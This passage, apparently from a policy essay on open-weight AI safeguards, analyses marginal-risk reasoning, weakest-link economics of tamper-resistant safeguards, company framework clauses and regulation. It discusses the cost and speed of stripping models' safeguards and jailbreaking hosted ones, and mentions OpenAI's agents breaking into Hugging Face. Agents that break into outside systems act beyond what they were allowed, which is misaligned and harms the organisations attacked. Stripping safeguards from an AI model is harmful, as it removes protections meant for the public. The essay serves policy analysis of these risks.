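If the release doesn't reduce the total risk, $R_s$ is at least as large as $R_0$, so the safeguard's benefit can't exceed $R_u-R_0$. When good substitutes exist, that difference is small, and no safeguard can reduce the risk much. Tse and colleagues reason similarly when they recommend lighter measures for open models well below the closed frontier and standard evaluations for those that match it. They add that a comparison on release day isn't enough, because later fine-tuning may make a model more dangerous.

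Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't compare the benefits with the risks, and it can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### A baseline that rises with each release

The main objection to marginal-risk reasoning is that every release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose developers approve any model that raises the total risk by no more than 10%. The risk could reach 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases and 6.7 times after 20. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of such exponential growth. It calls comparing a developer's new open release with its previous ones "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

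Measuring the increase in risk in absolute terms helps a little. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. But if each release is allowed a fixed absolute increase, the total increase still has no upper limit unless the number of releases is limited.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, under a principle called GAMAB. It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so a safer system makes the standard stricter for the next one. Developers of open models, however, usually allow some increase in risk over existing models. A new model also doesn't replace older ones the way a new train can, because people can still download the older models.

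At least six of the 13 organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to competitors, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down for allowing a similar comparison.

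A fixed baseline would prevent the drift. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that companies are inconsistent about which baseline they use and recommends that they state it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline is also a poor guide to where a safeguard would help, because a model can look very dangerous compared with the technology of 2023 and still have five close substitutes.

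Developers need the current baseline to judge whether a safeguard on a particular model would change what attackers can do, and the fixed baseline to judge whether the total risk is still acceptable. A developer that uses only the current baseline could correctly conclude at each release that its safeguards make no difference, while the total risk keeps growing.

Some critics also object on moral grounds. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "everyone else is doing it" is rarely an acceptable excuse for putting people's lives at risk. Williams and colleagues make a related legal point with the example of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without that mine, but courts in some places would hold all five operators liable.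 Five developers with equally capable open models are in a similar position, because attackers can switch to another model in the group unless all five add a strong safeguard.

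## Does a safeguard help if other developers do not adopt it?

A safeguard that only one developer adopts helps while that developer's model is clearly better than every unprotected open model. For the leading open models of 2026, that period would have ranged from zero to about three months, depending on the capability. When several open models are equally good, an attacker can choose the one that is easiest to strip, so a safeguard makes no difference until all their developers have adopted one. No law in the EU, the United States or China seems to specify how hard an open model's safeguards must be to remove.

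### The lowest wall on the island

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round island divided into wedges. Each resident builds a seawall along their own piece of coast. A flood comes in over the lowest wall, so its height determines how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link public good.

Open models of equal capability have the same structure, because an attacker who can use any of them pays only the lowest tampering cost.

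Suppose three developers have equally good models that each cost \$200 to strip of safeguards, and a strong safeguard would raise that cost to \$20,000. The last column adds a hosted model that an attacker can jailbreak for \$500.

| Developers with the safeguard | Attacker's cost, open models only | Attacker's cost with the jailbreak available |
|---|---|---|
| None | \$200 | \$200 |
| One | \$200 | \$200 |
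| Two | \$200 | \$200 |
| All three | \$20,000 | \$500 |

The first two developers to adopt a safeguard pay for it but get no benefit until the third adopts it too. Even then, the jailbreak limits the benefit to \$300.

A developer usually has to decide without knowing what its rivals will do. If there are $n$ developers and each rival adopts the safeguard independently with probability $p$, the chance that all the rivals adopt it is $p^{\,n-1}$. If $p$ is 90%, that chance is 81% with two rivals and 39% with nine. In November 2025, the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, counted about 20 Chinese laboratories releasing high-quality open models and a comparable number in the United States. With 40 developers in total, each would have 39 rivals, and the chance would fall to 1.6%.

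That last figure is too pessimistic for the most dangerous capabilities, because most of those laboratories are far behind the leading developers. Developers' decisions also aren't independent, since a law or a shared technique could lead many of them to adopt a safeguard at once. But for ordinary scientific questions, which many open models can answer well enough, there seems to be little hope that every developer will adopt one voluntarily.

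### How much time a leader's safeguard buys

One open model is often more capable than the rest. If its safeguard holds, it delays attackers who need the model's full capability until an unprotected model catches up.

Suppose three rivals will match the leader after one, three and eight months. If only the leader has a safeguard, it delays attackers by one month. If the nearest rival also adopts one, the delay is three months, and if the second rival does too, it is eight. But if the second rival adopts one and the nearest doesn't, the delay is still one month. Partial adoption can therefore help when models differ in capability, provided it includes the developers closest behind the leader.

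An attacker blocked by a safeguard on the best open model only has to wait for the next comparable open model without that safeguard. This wait may be much shorter than the four to eight months open models usually take to match closed ones, so the gap between open and closed models is the wrong way to measure it. The releases of 2026 give a rough idea of its length.

| Capability | Leading open model | Next one from another developer | Time a lasting safeguard would have bought |
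|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits | GLM-5.2, June | Kimi K3, July | About one month |
| Building exploits | Kimi K3, July | GLM-5.3, late August | One to two months |
| Building exploits | GLM-5.3, late August | None reported by the end of November | About three months so far |
| Graduate-level science questions | GLM-5.2, June | DeepSeek V4 Pro, already out when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 | Little or none |

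These are only a few releases, and testers didn't give every model the same tests. The third lead may also be shorter than measured, because a rival could have caught up without anyone testing for it. At the \$1 million of expected harm a month assumed earlier, these periods are worth between nothing and about \$3 million. Using the gap with closed models instead would give \$4 million to \$8 million.

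When leads are this short, a safeguard also doesn't have to last as long. One that took a capable team two months to break would have lasted for all of Kimi K3's lead. For the leading model, the time an attack takes may therefore matter more than its price. A well-funded group could pay \$20,000 for an attack that takes a weekend, and the safeguard would have delayed the group by two days. Collecting the training data that filtering removed could take much longer, which is a reason to prefer filtering for this purpose. But nobody has yet shown that any safeguard on a model of this size lasts two months, and a stripped GLM-5.3 was being sold within days.

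### Who pays and who benefits

The developer bears the expense of the safeguard. Filtering data can take little computing, but Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter didn't work, and may then have to retrain the model. They also note that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents.

Customers don't seem to reward developers for adding safeguards. Congressional investigators asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, how they choose models. All three named performance, cost, latency and flexibility, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Customers who want flexibility may even avoid models with certain safeguards. Anysphere built its own programming model on Kimi K2.5, and a safeguard that made fine-tuning harder in general would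 drive away that kind of customer. Filtering out a narrow subject such as pathogen design wouldn't bother most businesses, though.

Warnings may not change what customers buy. American phone carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying Huawei and ZTE equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, because it was affordable and it worked (House Homeland Security Committee and House select committee on China, 2026).

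The benefit goes mainly to people who have no dealings with the developer. Let $b$ be what the developer itself gains if every equally capable model has a strong safeguard, and $k$ what its own safeguard costs. If the developer cares only about its own gains and losses, it adopts when

$$p^{\,n-1}\, b > k$$

Suppose $b$ is \$10 million and $k$ is \$1 million. With two rivals, the developer should adopt if it thinks each has at least a 32% chance of doing the same. With nine rivals, that threshold rises to 77%. Each developer may therefore wait for the others, even though they would all be better off if everyone adopted.

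Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods. One low wall lets the sea flood the whole island, so people have less reason to leave the work to their neighbours than they do with most public goods. But his islanders would lose their own land, while a developer may receive only a small share of a safeguard's benefit. If the \$10 million is the benefit to everyone and the developer receives only 5% of it, $b$ is \$500,000. The developer then wouldn't spend \$1 million even if it were certain that all its rivals would. Agreement among developers solves the waiting problem, but the problem of the developer's small share needs something like legal liability, a regulation, or a developer that cares about the public's losses.

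Companies do accept burdensome safeguards when they have their own reasons. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow its releases. These measures protect models on OpenAI's own servers, where another incident would damage the company directly. The developer of an open model has less at stake, since it may never learn who misused a copy.

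### Can an early adopter bring the others along?

Going first may be worthwhile even if the first safeguard stops nobody, because it can influence other developers. In the example with two rivals, adopting was worthwhile only if a developer put each rival's chance of adopting at 32% or more. Once one rival has visibly adopted, the developer needs to put the other's chance at only 10%. An early adopter that published a cheaper method would also lower $k$.

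The evidence is mixed on whether one developer's work lowers costs for others. Some builders of open datasets have published the programs they used to select and clean their text, so others don't have to start over. But Casper and colleagues find that developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered or how much computing it took, so rivals can't tell what worked. Keeping a method secret does little to reduce other developers' costs. Closed-model companies can also contribute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentions promising joint research with the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open models safer.

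There is little sign that safeguards are becoming a norm among open-weight developers. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and published its worst-case tests in August 2025. A year later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with refusals that were easy to bypass, although it had helped Concordia AI write a risk management framework for open models. This is a weak test of whether safeguards spread, because gpt-oss's filter had no obvious effect on its biology scores, so rivals had little reason to copy it. They might be more likely to copy a safeguard that worked.

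The better argument for adopting a safeguard first is that regulators can't reasonably demand something nobody has built. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a rule can't require an unbreakable safeguard. It would have to specify how much work an attack should take, perhaps as a number of training steps or a budget. Early adopters could show which figures are achievable and what achieving them requires. The best way to do this would be to let outsiders attack the model before its release, because these defences have done poorly in later tests by other teams.

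### What governments require

The European rules come closest to requiring resistance to tampering. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Above that level, open models lose the exemptions they otherwise get under the Act. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code calls for safety measures that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and that take into account how the model is released. It doesn't specify how many steps of fine-tuning a safeguard should withstand. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

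The European threshold could also miss some important open models. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took well under half the computation needed to reach it. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, but the developer isn't presumed to be covered.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The Act lets developers choose their safeguards and doesn't set a standard for how hard those safeguards should be to remove.

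OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies both sets of rules. OpenAI says it considers a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It treats one round of capability tests as a lower bound on what later users might get from the model, which is the right approach for published weights. But the framework sets no minimum cost or duration for an attack, so an outsider couldn't use it to judge whether an open model's safeguards were strong enough.

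The US federal government has concentrated on where open models come from. In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, the Trump administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, but it had not restricted the models or punished their developers. The House committees' report of 20 November groups its recommendations under headings such as building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information on threats and penalising illicit copying, but none of the headings concerns making safeguards harder to remove.

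These measures could change which models American businesses use, but criminals wouldn't comply with a disclosure requirement. A requirement that applied only to American developers would also leave out most of the open models that Americans already use. Uren reports that open models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of American usage in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That figure excludes anyone who runs a model privately.

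Some American lawmakers proposed a "kill switch" for AI models after the attack on Hugging Face, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. A company could build one for a model on its own servers, but a user with the weights could remove the switch or run the model offline.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to what someone abroad does with downloaded weights. The framework that Z.ai helped write is more relevant to tampering, but it is voluntary. The government also has political reasons to avoid restricting releases. Fortune (2026) described President Xi Jinping in July as taking the same "pro-openness, anti-restriction" position as American supporters of open models.

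None of the changes in October and November 2026 seems to have added a requirement about tampering. The American midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may act faster than Congress. A state could make its own developers safer, but it would have little influence over a laboratory in Beijing.

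### Clauses that let a company respond to a rival

Under some company policies, one developer's release of a model without safeguards can lead others to relax theirs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed.

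The clause makes some sense, because a strict safeguard on OpenAI's model may only inconvenience honest users if an attacker can get the same help from an unprotected model. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer also prevents a simple race to the bottom, since two companies with the same clause couldn't each drop below the other. But it constrains OpenAI much less when a rival has almost no safeguards, because nearly any safeguard would be more protective. In practice, the main constraint would have to be the check on overall risk, and OpenAI would be assessing its own decision.

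The clause doesn't distinguish between open and hosted models, but relaxing a safeguard would be harder to justify on an open one. If OpenAI has misjudged the rival, it can tighten a hosted model's filters again, but it can't recall published weights.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the clause. GLM-5.3 would have been an obvious occasion to use it, at least for hacking, but in the following months OpenAI tightened its requirements and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's own models were further ahead by then, so GLM-5.3 wasn't a full substitute for them. The clause may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to Constantin.

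In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, however, OpenAI judges whether a model meaningfully helps novices create biological or chemical threats by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2026 can't make a model look less dangerous by that standard. OpenAI could therefore acknowledge that a model is dangerous and still use the other clause to argue that it didn't need strong safeguards.

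### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, reports that American officials might ban Chinese open models led to a public argument about how to regulate open weights. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published a letter defending open weights (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). By 3 August, it had more than 270 signatories (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The later list includes OpenAI and Google, which were missing at first, but not Anthropic.

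The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control a released model and modified copies are hard to trace. They argue against prohibition, saying that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models. They also think relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas.

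CNA reports that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open model to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents, because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. This supports the claim that defenders need capable models, but it doesn't show that publishing such a model helps defenders more than attackers.

Amodei replied a few days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants safety tests to be mandatory before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The testing would have to be global and include China, which he thinks may be possible because biological attacks threaten China too.

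He disagrees with the signatories about who benefits from open access. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. The signatories' best examples come from software, where a defender can sometimes release a fix within days. He could be right about biology and the signatories about software, which is a reason to set rules by capability instead of treating all open models alike.

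Both sides oppose a ban, so they are closer than the argument suggested. They disagree mainly about what should happen before a release. Amodei would make developers test for danger first, whereas the signatories want evidence of harm before restrictions. Waiting for harm is risky with open weights, because nobody can withdraw a model after the harm appears. But if some countries ignored a testing rule, attackers could use their untested models, so Amodei's proposal depends heavily on the international agreement he hopes for.

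The arguments on both sides match commercial interests. Closed-model companies stand to gain from stricter scrutiny of open models, and David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and DoorDash, which signed the letter, was one of the companies whose use of Chinese models the House committees studied.

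The programmer antirez replied to Amodei that leaks from closed laboratories are a bigger danger than open releases, because developers test open models before publishing them and similar models have usually been available for some time. He is right that one insider could leak a closed model. But there has been no confirmed leak of a leading closed model's weights for almost three years, while developers publish strong open models every few months, sometimes after little testing. He and Amodei agree that developers may be able to make open models safer by changing how they train them, which for antirez means leaving certain branches of science out of the training data.

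### Measures that don't depend on every developer

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses. To make a virus from a genetic sequence, someone has to obtain the DNA, often from a company that makes it to order. DNA synthesis screening means checking each order for dangerous sequences and verifying who the customer is. Righetti and colleagues recommend making screening mandatory and overseeing cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. They think these physical controls will be harder for AI agents to get around than refusals or data filters.

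An attacker can also get around DNA screening by ordering from a company that doesn't do it, which is the main reason to make screening mandatory, preferably in many countries. Mandatory screening still seems more practical than getting every AI developer to cooperate, because DNA companies ship a physical product to an address, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights anonymously. Current screening systems miss some new designs, but Righetti and colleagues note that AI tools can also help find them.

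Controlling hazardous datasets can work without wide cooperation if only one laboratory has the data. That laboratory can vet each user, and model developers don't have to do anything. Righetti and colleagues cite one proposal for such controls, a tiered system called Biosecurity Data Levels.

An experiment with Evo 2 shows that withholding a dataset achieves little when its contents are already public. Black and colleagues had withheld their collection of viral genomes. Claude Code noticed that the collection was unpublished, asked whether to contact them or rebuild it from public sources, and rebuilt it when told to.

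The equivalent defence against hacking is to fix software flaws before attackers can find them. A developer can help by giving vetted defenders a model before everyone else gets one as capable. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The company had reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, along with proposed patches.

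A fix protects everyone who installs it against any model that could have exploited the flaw, though many organisations install updates slowly. Vetted access helps only users the company has approved by the time they need it. Hugging Face, for example, had to look elsewhere during an attack.

The developer of an open model can do something similar with a staged release, by hosting the model first and publishing the weights later. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans while it still controls the model. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3, delaying the weights by two weeks. A longer delay would give defenders more time, but the developer would lose customers if a rival published an equally good model first.
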